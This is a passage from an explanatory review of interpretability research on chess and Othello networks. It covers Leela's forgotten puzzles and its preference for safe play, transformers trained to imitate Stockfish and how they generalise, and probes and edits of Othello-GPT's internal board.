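The network's top move can keep changing until the late layers. In one mate in two, Black has to sacrifice a knight on g3. The readout favors queen moves at first, then captures in the early layers, and by layer 9 a queen check that loses the queen. At layer 12 it gives 51.7% to a rook move. The sacrifice becomes the top move for good only at layer 13, and its final probability is 87.5%. The sequence looks like a series of increasingly sophisticated rules of thumb. It need not mean that Leela considers and rejects each move, since an intermediate layer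 may hold information that later layers use but the policy head cannot yet read.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct move is Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using nearly the same filters as for the solved puzzles. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, which suggests that it can handle the rest of the combination.

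One forgotten puzzle is a mate in two that begins with the queen capturing on f1. The capture has a probability of 88.3% at layer 12, 30.6% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the output, where Leela gives a higher probability to moving the queen to c8, which loses. The value head gives the original position a 96.0% chance of defeat, but a 99.8% chance of victory once the queen has captured. Layer 12 thus gives the mating move a high probability even though the win estimate is close to zero. This is a problem for the critic's test, because it shows that a low estimate doesn't prove that the network failed to find the line.

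In this example, the logit lens alone cannot show whether look-ahead contributes to the choice of move. The capture is already the top choice at layer 0, with a probability of 45.7%, long before the network could have worked out a mate, and a simple preference for taking pieces would explain that. To test for look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles. In this position, removing the one attention weight in L12H12 that links the 3rd move to the 1st cut the final probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

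The team counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the target square of the 3rd move did more damage than 95% of the same patches on random squares. It was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test. Probes identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so at least part of the difference may come from the positions themselves.

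A harder test is whether the correct move needs this information to rank first. The team selected 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. Cutting the link in L12H12 displaced the move in 29.9% of them, and also cutting a similar link in layer 13 raised this to 44.4%. Cutting L12H12's strongest other link instead displaced the move in 5.8%. In the puzzles where the move stayed first, the information may have travelled by other routes, or the move may have ranked first for simpler reasons, such as being a capture with check.

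None of this rules out stored patterns, since a memorised multi-move pattern would produce the same results. The experiments do show that whatever represents the 3rd move in solved puzzles usually remains active when Leela plays something else.

### Safe play in the last layer

The reversal often happens very late. The correct move leads in about 44% of the forgotten puzzles at layer 13 and in 63.4% after the last layer's attention step, so that step helps on balance. The final feed-forward network then demotes the move. This network can only reweigh information already at each square, so it cannot bring in a new line from elsewhere on the board.

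The moves that win and the moves that replace them differ in character. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, while in 68.3% Leela chooses a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play and measured it with terms from an old version of Stockfish, which scored features such as the safety of the king by hand-written rules. For a term c, the preference of layer ℓ is

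Δc(ℓ) = Σₘ πₗ(m) · [c(s after m) − c(s)]

A layer's preference for c is the average change in c if moves were picked with that layer's probabilities. Suppose a layer gives 60% to a check that raises the threat score by 40 points and 40% to a retreat that lowers it by 10. Its preference for threats is 24 − 4, or 20 points. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that made threats and exposed the enemy king. The late layers gave more weight to moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

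The team tested whether this shift causes the errors by steering the network against it. They used ordinary game positions to find the direction in the activations that most increased the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way on all 64 squares at layer 13. With this steering, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles not used to choose the direction or its strength. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved, raising its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

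But with the same steering towards aggression, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to recover. The steering makes checks, captures and sacrifices more likely, and these are often the right moves in puzzles. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with one of them. This bias may also explain some of the 71.7%.

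Sandmann and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each of 31 Stockfish terms separates such moves from others. Steering on terms that separate them better tends to recover more forgotten puzzles, but the correlation is only 0.45, and steering on the opponent's threats works better than this relationship predicts. A preference for safe play is therefore a well-supported cause of the errors, but it is less certain how many errors it accounts for, and the team does not know how the network implements it.

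### What the training search would have chosen

Leela's errors in favor of the safe move probably did not come from its training labels. Sandmann and colleagues took the search that produced those labels and ran it with its original settings on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, their labels would have favored the correct move.

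The loss shows why training might nevertheless produce a last layer that spoils them:

| | Loss at layer 13 | Loss in the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles (8,648) | 1.716 | 2.223 |
| Solved puzzles (23,601) | 1.026 | 0.523 |

The last layer makes the predictions worse on forgotten puzzles but halves the loss on solved ones. It lowers the average loss over both sets combined from 1.21 to 0.98. Training reduces the average loss over its data, so it can favour a habit that helps in most positions even if the habit overrides a correct calculation in a few. The network learns both the calculation and the habit by matching the same kind of label.

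A network can therefore have an algorithm without acting on it. Patching and ablation show that a represented line influences the score of a move. In the mate in two, information about the 3rd move raises the capture's probability from 1.0% to 5.8%, but the queen move to c8 remains far ahead. Predicting what Leela will play also requires knowing how strongly it favors other moves, so a wrong move doesn't show that the network lacked the solution. Similarly, a model might not act on a goal implanted in it.

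### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues describe a comparable failure in BT4, in a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. When the researchers removed White's own pawn from g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Deleting the internal feature that detects this pawn, while leaving the board unchanged, raised it to 90.6%.

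They attribute this to the network overvaluing defence. With the pawn on g2, the network treats the queen as protected and the position as stable, so it is less likely to attack. This resembles the smaller network's preference for safe play, but there is little direct evidence for the explanation. Steering the feature associated with the queen's protection raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.62%, whereas removing the pawn more than tripled it, so something else must account for most of the pawn's influence.

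A program that searched even one move deep would find that the capture on h7 is checkmate, regardless of the pawn on g2. BT4 solves nearly all Lichess mates in one, so this position is a rare exception, but it suggests that the network usually finds such mates by weighing features of the position, without reliably checking where each candidate move leads.

This is compatible with the parallel pathways described earlier, in which largely separate sets of features support BT4's two leading moves. The sets remain mostly separate when the two moves have similar probabilities, which is when comparing them would be most useful. In positions where the probabilities are within 20 percentage points of each other, the overlap is 8.39%, or about 15 of the 100 features in each list. It reaches 13.7% when both moves start from the same square.

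Parallel pathways are not enough for search as defined earlier. An image classifier may also score "cat" and "dog" from different features and output whichever scores higher, without considering what follows from either answer. Some of BT4's pathways contain a continuation. When it finds the knight sacrifice on g6, features for the rook's later attack on h4 are active and feed into the knight move's score. But Lin and colleagues' measures of overlap and influence do not test whether the rival move's pathway also contains a similar continuation.

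The forgotten puzzles indicate more directly that any comparison of where the moves lead is missing or unreliable. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of them, Leela's value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one Leela chose. A program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would therefore nearly always pick correctly. Leela's external search does use such estimates, but it needs a separate forward pass for each position it evaluates. It finds the correct move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions, and in 99.1% with 2,048.

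## Chess transformers trained to copy Stockfish

Leela's labels came from an engine trained by self-play, and its network was trained on game results as well as moves. In a simpler setup, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Stockfish evaluate positions from human games, then trained transformers to reproduce the evaluations. The transformers played no games during training and were never given game results.

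### Fifteen billion labelled moves

The team downloaded 10 million games played on Lichess in February 2023 and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million. Stockfish then scored every legal move in each position. It gives its evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the team converted a score of c centipawns into a win percentage:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 · c))

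A one-pawn advantage becomes 59%, and a three-pawn advantage becomes 75%. Every forced mate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes. The team divided the scale into 128 equal bins, and the network learned to give each bin a probability. The target also puts some weight on bins near the correct one, so small errors are penalised less than large ones.

The collection, called ChessBench, supports three training targets. The puzzle scores below are for networks with 9 million parameters, trained on labels from 1 million games:

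| Target | What the network predicts | How the agent picks a move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | Stockfish's top choice | Plays the most probable move | 65.7% |
| Value of a position | Win percentage for the side to move | Tries each legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent worst off | 77.5% |
| Value of a move | Win percentage after a given move | Scores each legal move and picks the highest | 83.3% |

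Training on move values works best largely because each position supplies about 30 of them. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three networks the same 40 million labels, the two trained on values played equally well, but the one trained to copy the best moves was still about 250 Elo points weaker. The researchers suspect that its labels contain too little information, since they don't record how good the other moves were.

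### Paying for search in advance

Ruoss and colleagues call their method amortised planning. An ordinary engine runs a new search in every position. Here Stockfish searches only while the training data is being prepared, and the trained network reuses the results in positions that Stockfish never evaluated. At 50 milliseconds each, the 15.3 billion move evaluations take 8,864 days on a single processor, or about 24 years. Once trained, the largest network takes 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move, compared with about 1.5 seconds for the Stockfish procedure that produced the labels.

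A search works out a position's value from the positions that can follow it. With 30 legal moves per position, there are 810,000 lines of four single moves, although a good engine skips most of them. The network learns to map a position directly to that value, and its training doesn't require it to follow any of those lines.

Giving Stockfish more time to search doesn't necessarily produce a better network. A 9-million-parameter network solved 84.0% of puzzles when trained on labels from Stockfish with 0.05 seconds per move, and 83.3% when Stockfish had 0.5 seconds. At that size, the network's capacity seems to matter more than how deeply Stockfish has searched.

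### Strength, width and depth

The main networks learned move values from all 10 million games:

| Agent | Layers | Numbers per token | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 8 | 256 | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 8 | 1,024 | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 16 | 1,024 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | – | – | 2711 | 99.8% |

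The largest network is rated 412 Elo points below Stockfish, which means it would score about 9% against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. The team doesn't know whether larger networks would close the gap.

Making the network four times as wide, with the same number of layers, added 234 Elo points. Doubling the layers then added only 40. A network that relied on long chains of calculation might have gained more from the extra layers, but improvements also get harder as play gets stronger. Ruoss and colleagues separately varied the depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles. They had reasoned that a deeper network could carry out more steps of a search. The levelling-off beyond 8 layers gives that idea little support, though the deeper networks also had to be narrower. Networks of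 7 million parameters or more began to overfit when trained on only 10,000 games, but not on 100,000.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which the team calls grandmaster level. Against bots on the same site, it reached 2299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) does not use the word "grandmaster" for such networks, because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks at classical time controls.

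Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. People often resign lost games, whereas bots play on. People and bots rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes more severely. Strong players who reviewed the games found that a single tactical blunder per game explained most of the losses to bots. In one game, the network captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop, White advanced a pawn to g4, and after the network's next move the white queen took the bishop. A search four single moves deep would have revealed this loss.

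The agent also had some help in winning positions. When its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, it played Stockfish's choice. Without this help, it might switch between winning plans without completing any of them, because a mate in three and a mate in five both count as 100%, so the scores don't favor the faster one, and the network keeps no record of the plan behind its previous move.

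### Thirty times less computation

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) compared these agents with an early version of the Chessformer, the transformer design used in Leela. The largest Chessformer network, with 243 million parameters, learned from 500 million self-play games in which an earlier network had searched 600 positions per move. It reached 2347 Elo and needed 12.8 billion arithmetic operations per move, while Ruoss and colleagues' largest network reached 2299 Elo and needed 427 billion.

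Most of this reduction in computation comes from how the agents choose a move. Ruoss and colleagues' agent runs its network once for every legal move, an average of 20 runs by Monroe and Chalmers' count. Each run takes about 21 billion operations, only 1.7 times as many as the Chessformer needs. When the Chessformer also evaluates every legal move, its computation rises to 256 billion operations and its rating to 2385.

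The Chessformer therefore loses only 38 points by choosing directly in one forward pass. That fits the suspicion that best-move labels hold too little information, since the Chessformer's labels record how much the search explored each move. But AlphaZero's older network, which learned from the same kind of labels, loses 215 points by choosing directly.

The network's design may also contribute. Monroe and colleagues argue that the position codes used by Ruoss and colleagues treat the board as a line of text, which weakens the connection between opposite corners even though they share a diagonal. But Ruoss and colleagues report using learned position codes, which need not have this effect.

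### Why strength doesn't prove internal search

Ruoss and colleagues describe their agents as playing without explicit search, but an ordinary program outside the network compares the moves by having the network score each legal one and picking the highest. Miłosz and colleagues call this a one-ply value lookup, a ply being a single move by one side. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, say it can be seen as a search of depth one. The network only has to evaluate one move at a time, so even perfect play would not show that it compares alternatives internally. The best-move network must choose within one forward pass, but it could do so with learned preferences for certain kinds of move.

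Success on new positions doesn't show that the network searches internally either. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the large puzzle set occur in the training data, so the network can't solve the rest by looking up whole boards. Ruoss and colleagues take this to rule out memorisation, and conclude that an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation can be distilled into a transformer. But a new board usually contains familiar patterns, such as a trapped king or an undefended queen. A network could combine thousands of these into an accurate value without working out any of the moves that follow.

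The agent can solve a long puzzle without seeing its end, because after each reply it receives the new position and scores the legal moves again. Ruoss and colleagues say that its success relies entirely on good value estimates. Miłosz and colleagues also warn about using puzzles to judge play. When they fine-tuned a Leela network on puzzles alone, it improved at tactics more than any other version in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points.

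Ye and colleagues tested the effect of training a network to predict future moves and positions explicitly. They trained small networks, with about 7 million parameters, on positions from 10,000 games. A network trained to copy the best move matched Stockfish's choice in 22.1% of test positions. Another network, which predicted the best move together with the next three positions and moves on Stockfish's preferred line and refined the whole prediction over 20 rounds, matched it in 41.3%. When the second network predicted future moves without the positions between them, the match rate fell to 15.1%.

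The small best-move network evidently had not developed an equally useful form of look-ahead by itself. The comparison isn't quite even, since the other network had richer labels and more computation per move. With 100,000 games, the difference narrowed from 19 points to 12, and a much larger network may narrow it further.

### Boards missing from the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters on the best moves in ChessBench. They first removed every board on which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions, which arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, made up less than half a percent of the 528 million boards. The team then tested the network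 without restricting it to legal moves.

| Test boards | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's top move | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Other boards with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

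The network solved 58.8% of familiar puzzles from beginning to end, and 54.7% of unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that its tactics don't depend on having seen the exact combination of pieces. But the unfamiliar puzzles may have been easier, because their solutions were slightly shorter on average (3.4 moves instead of 3.7).

The network's few illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles all involved moving a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is because moving it would expose its own king. To spot a pin, the network must account for how the board would look after the move. It failed in only 4 of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece, so it handles this immediate consequence well, whether by calculating or by recognising the pattern.

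The boards of knights and rooks were extreme, giving White 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks against a lone black king. A typical board has about 70 legal moves, so a player picking among them at random would match Stockfish's first choice on one or two boards in a hundred, and one of its top ten on about 14. The network still follows the rules for how pieces move, but by this measure it chooses among legal moves hardly better than at random.

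Part of that failure may come from the training labels. White is winning overwhelmingly on these boards, and many moves may lead to mate. ChessBench treats all forced mates as equal and breaks ties arbitrarily, so the network never learned to prefer the fastest one, whereas Stockfish's ranking distinguishes between them. The network may therefore keep the win in most of these positions, even though it chooses Stockfish's move in only 2% of them.

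Agreement with Stockfish's top ten moves is also hard to interpret in the opening. A shuffled starting position has at most 20 legal moves, so the top ten includes at least half of them.

### Chess960 and Horde

Chess960 keeps the rules of chess but shuffles the pieces on each player's back rank, which makes memorised openings useless. Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in tournaments against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels. The network scored 61% and came third of six in standard chess, but scored 36% and came fifth in Chess960. Its Elo rating relative to the different Stockfish levels fell by between 224 and 253 points. Stockfish, playing at a strong level, had made the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the network didn't have to handle the shuffled opening itself.

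On Lichess, the same network was rated 1550 in very fast standard games and 1571 in Chess960, so it seemed to play no worse in Chess960. But its opponents were people in only 14% of those standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and their average rating was 1572 in the standard games and 2041 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose the benefit of their memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches as before. The tournament is the better test because the opponents are the same in both games.

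Horde changes the game much more. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last, with 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black. The input doesn't indicate that the aim has changed, and an ordinary preference for capturing pieces would often help Black, so the wins as Black don't show that the network adapted to the new aim.

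Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the performance of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network collapses on Chess960, and they conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they did not measure how well it plays. The closest measurement is Ruoss and colleagues' test of their smallest network, whose Lichess rating fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960.

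Lomasov and colleagues measured how well probes could detect six human concepts in the activations. One is a knight outpost, an advanced square where a knight is hard to drive away. Probes trained on standard positions recognised outposts with 83.6% accuracy in standard chess and 72.4% in Chess960. Across all concepts and types of probe, accuracy dropped by about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from training the probes only on standard positions. Probes trained only on Chess960 also had low accuracy, but the team had just 40 Chess960 positions per concept.

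The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mészáros and colleagues found that rules and short tactics carry over well to unfamiliar boards. Lomasov and colleagues found that the network's representation of broader strategic features carries over less well, or at least takes a different form. A network with both properties would make legal moves and solve many puzzles in Chess960, but it would lose games because it misjudged quieter positions.

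Neither result shows whether the network searches. A program that looks ahead must still evaluate the positions it reaches, and it will play unfamiliar positions badly if its evaluations depend on familiar arrangements of pieces. Explicit search can correct some bad evaluations by following the moves further. If these networks calculate internally, that helps them less in unfamiliar positions than Stockfish's search helps Stockfish.

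### What researchers have examined inside

The probes read human concepts most accurately in the early layers, where accuracy reaches 80–85% for some concepts. It typically falls to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. A simpler explanation is that the last layers need only the information that determines the move's value, so the network can discard a concept once it has used it. The team did not alter the activations, so the experiment can't show whether the network uses these concepts at all.

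Mészáros and colleagues tracked their network's output probabilities during training. The network first learned to move only its own pieces, then to make a legal move, and later to give nearly all its probability to legal moves. These measurements of its behaviour don't show how it computes a move.

None of this work looks for future moves in the activations of a network trained on Stockfish's labels, or tests whether its output depends on them. Jenner and colleagues found their evidence for look-ahead in Leela, and the later studies by Sandmann and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also examined Leela. The same methods should be usable here, since the input has one token for each square. An experimenter could have a move-value network score the knight sacrifice on g6 while patching the activations on h4, where the rook would later give mate. If this lowered the predicted win percentage much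 more than patching other squares did, the score would depend on information stored at h4.

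## Othello-GPT: a board learned from lists of moves

In the chess experiments described so far, the network received the position as input. Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues built, receives only a list of moves, so it has to work out the position itself. Planning depends on a similar ability, because a network can't judge where a series of moves leads without tracking what each one changes.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied, but not who holds them, because a disc can change colour many times.

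### Sixty words and no board

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square that starts empty. Each word is represented by a list of numbers that starts out random, so nothing in the input indicates that B4 is next to C4. The network reads the moves so far and predicts the next one. Li and colleagues trained one version on their 20 million random games and another on the championship games.

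In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) describe each move in the random games as a uniform choice among the legal moves. The best possible prediction therefore gives every legal move the same probability. After Black opens on C5, for example, White has three legal replies, and giving each a probability of one third produces a loss of ln 3 (1.10). A network that tracked only which squares were empty would have to spread its prediction evenly over all 59, for a loss of 4.08.

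When the games are random, the loss rewards a network for knowing which moves are legal but not which are good. Predicting these games well can therefore show that the network tracks the board, but not that it plans.

The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first in 0.01% of test positions, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain the low rates, because a network trained without any game that opened on C5 had an error rate of only 0.02%.

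### Reading and flipping a disc

The team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the network represents the board. For the network trained on random games, a probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares when reading the activations after layer 7, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. For the network trained on championship games, the lowest error was 9.4%. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, never had an error below 20% on either network.

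Li and colleagues then altered the internal board to see whether the predictions would follow. Write x for the activations at the latest move, p(x) for the probe's reading of them and B′ for the board that the team wanted the probe to report. They repeatedly applied

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where L measures how far the reading is from B′ and α sets the size of the step. Each step nudges the activations towards a state that the probe reads as B′.

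The opening shows what such an edit should do. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5 and captures D5, leaving White with only E4. White can now play C4, C6 or E6. An experimenter then edits the activations so that they represent D5 as white again. On the edited board, C6 is no longer legal because D5 already belongs to White. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each would capture a black disc between it and D5, and C4 and E6 remain legal. If the network relies on its internal board, its five most probable moves should now be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, even though the list of moves is unchanged.

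This edited position can't occur in a real game, because Black's move to C5 is legal only if it captures D5. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 positions that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it could not. They counted an error for each legal move missing from the network's top predictions and for each illegal move among them. In the example, a network whose top predictions were still C4, C6 and E6 after the edit would make four errors by including C6 and omitting B5, D3 and F5.

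Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The unreachable boards are stronger evidence that the network derives legal moves from an internal board, because it can't have learned the legal moves for those boards from any game.

Editing a single layer was not enough. In one case, the team flipped the disc on C4 in the fifth layer, and the next layer restored its original colour, presumably from information about earlier moves that the edit hadn't changed. They had to repeat the edit layer by layer until the network no longer reversed it.

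### Mine, yours, empty

Nanda and colleagues found a simpler description of the same internal board. They trained linear probes on the network trained on random games to classify each square as empty, held by the player about to move ("mine") or held by the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty reached 75%.

The difference arises because the players alternate turns. After Black's move to C5, the disc on D5 is "yours", because White is about to move. One move later, if it is still black, it is "mine". A direction in the activations that represents "mine" therefore means black on Black's turns and white on White's, and a weighted sum can't correct for this switch. Some of the network's attention heads also attend only to one player's moves, as expected if it tracks the board this way.

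With linear probes, an edit takes a single addition at each layer:

x ← x + αv

Here v is the probe's direction for one state of one square. To turn D5 white in the example, an experimenter would add D5's "mine" direction. Nanda and colleagues reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 this way, about as well as the earlier method did. They could also erase a disc by adding its square's "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports near-perfect edits with directions from linear probes.

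The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for each flipped disc, and their probe for flips reached an F1 score of 97 out of 100. Subtracting one disc's direction made the network predict moves as if that disc had not been flipped. This edit reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, though it was less reliable than the other edits.

### Seven language models

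In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each model's top-ranked move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Prior training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had seen few games.

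When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as a test of longer-term planning, but they scored only whether the moves were legal, so a network could pass without planning ahead, by updating the board after its own move. The size of the increase is puzzling, because after a legal first move the second prediction should be no harder than any other in a random game.

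They also compared the models by learning a linear map from one model's final activations to another's. After this alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this much stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probes provided.

That conclusion seems too strong. The last layer mainly prepares the next prediction, so two networks that predict similar moves may have similar activations there, whether or not they represent the board similarly. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games and still ranked an illegal move first in 24–38% of random-game positions. The replication firmly supports the claim that many kinds of language model can learn the rules from lists of moves. The evidence for an internal board still comes mainly from the probes and edits.

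### A collection of local rules

Probes and edits don't show how the network computes the board. An ordinary program would update the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a whole game, but Othello-GPT has only eight.

Researchers who examined individual neurons in 2024 concluded that the network probably combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, responds when the latest move is A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It pushes the internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as held by the player who has just moved. This is correct if the move captured the discs on B4 and C4, but the neuron can also fire without that capture, and later layers then have to correct the result. The neuron doesn't apply the same rule anywhere else on the board.

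The researchers found a similar arrangement for legal moves. In total, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For about three quarters of them, a neuron in the later layers almost perfectly detects either that pattern alone or a small group of patterns that allow the same move. Disabling one of these neurons typically lowered the probability the network gave to the corresponding move by only 1.5%, so the network must have several ways of recognising that a move is legal.

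The network doesn't always need the complete board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Few squares are empty by then, and many of those are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

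Local rules are compatible with an internal board and may produce it. But, as in the dispute over Leela, they would limit how well the network's knowledge generalises, because the network has to learn each rule for its own part of the board, and a rule may fail where examples were rare. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a compact procedure.

### Same board, same continuations

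If the network relies on local rules, its internal board might be inconsistent in ways that legal-move rates don't show. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate the problem with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. Players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

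They therefore test longer continuations. The network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, some continuation is legal after one list and illegal after the other, and the network should accept it only where it is legal. In the same-board test, the team samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after one list, and the network fails if it rejects any of them after the other.

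They also tried detours, in which they replaced some of the network's chosen moves with other legal ones and checked whether it could still finish the game legally. The results for Li and colleagues' two networks were very different:

| Othello-GPT version | Same board treated as the same | Differences drawn that are real | Real differences recognised | Legal games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
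| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | – |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

These results support the original claim about the random-game network, whose predictions are almost perfectly consistent with a single board. The championship network completes every game legally when experimenters don't intervene, but it usually fails to do so when they steer it into positions that experts rarely reach.

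Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast with taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained transformers to predict turn-by-turn directions, and nearly all the predicted turns were possible. Probes identified the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. But the model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 on the same-state test, and replacing one turn in a hundred at random reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. A model trained on random walks scored 0.50 and was hardly affected by detours until they made up most of the route. A probe can therefore succeed on a model whose predictions are inconsistent, which makes the agreement between the two methods on the random-game Othello network more informative.

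Models trained on random behaviour may have learned better world models because random behaviour visits more of the possible states, or because they had more data. Li and colleagues trained on nearly 180 times as many random games as championship games, and the taxi model trained on random walks had 91 million routes, while the one trained on shortest routes had 2.9 million. When Yuan and Søgaard trained models on 20,000 games of either kind, those without prior language training made fewer illegal predictions on championship games (5–18%) than on random ones (24–38%). Each model was tested on the kind of game it had learned from, so these figures don't show which would cope better with detours.

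### Using the board for something new

A network might use the board to find legal moves without being able to use it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving trained networks new tasks. They assigned each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its predictions for other move lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that uses the board to learn new tasks should give the same label to move lists that lead to the same board, and should not consistently give different boards the same label.

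On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training lowered the second score in the transformer and in the four other kinds of network tested. It raised the first score in those four, but not in the transformer.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. Such boards received more similar labels than boards with different legal moves. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a network of a different design to output the whole board. Even when it got some discs wrong, its board often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This is to be expected, because telling two boards apart doesn't lower the loss if the same moves are legal on both, now and later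 in the game.

These findings are compatible with the probe results, because a network can represent every disc in its middle layers and still rely on something simpler when it learns a new task from 100 examples. The team also trained their own networks, and at least some of these may have learned the game less well than Li and colleagues' model. One passage of the paper reports that the top prediction was legal about 90% of the time, while another gives nearly 100%.

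The distinction still matters for planning because knowing which moves are legal isn't enough to choose a good one. A network also has to use the board to estimate who is likely to win.

### The network that had strategy to copy

Only the network trained on championship games could have learned strategy. To look for signs of it, Li and colleagues altered each network's internal representation of one square at a time and measured how much the probability of its preferred move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too. The team attributes this to experts choosing moves based on features of the whole board.

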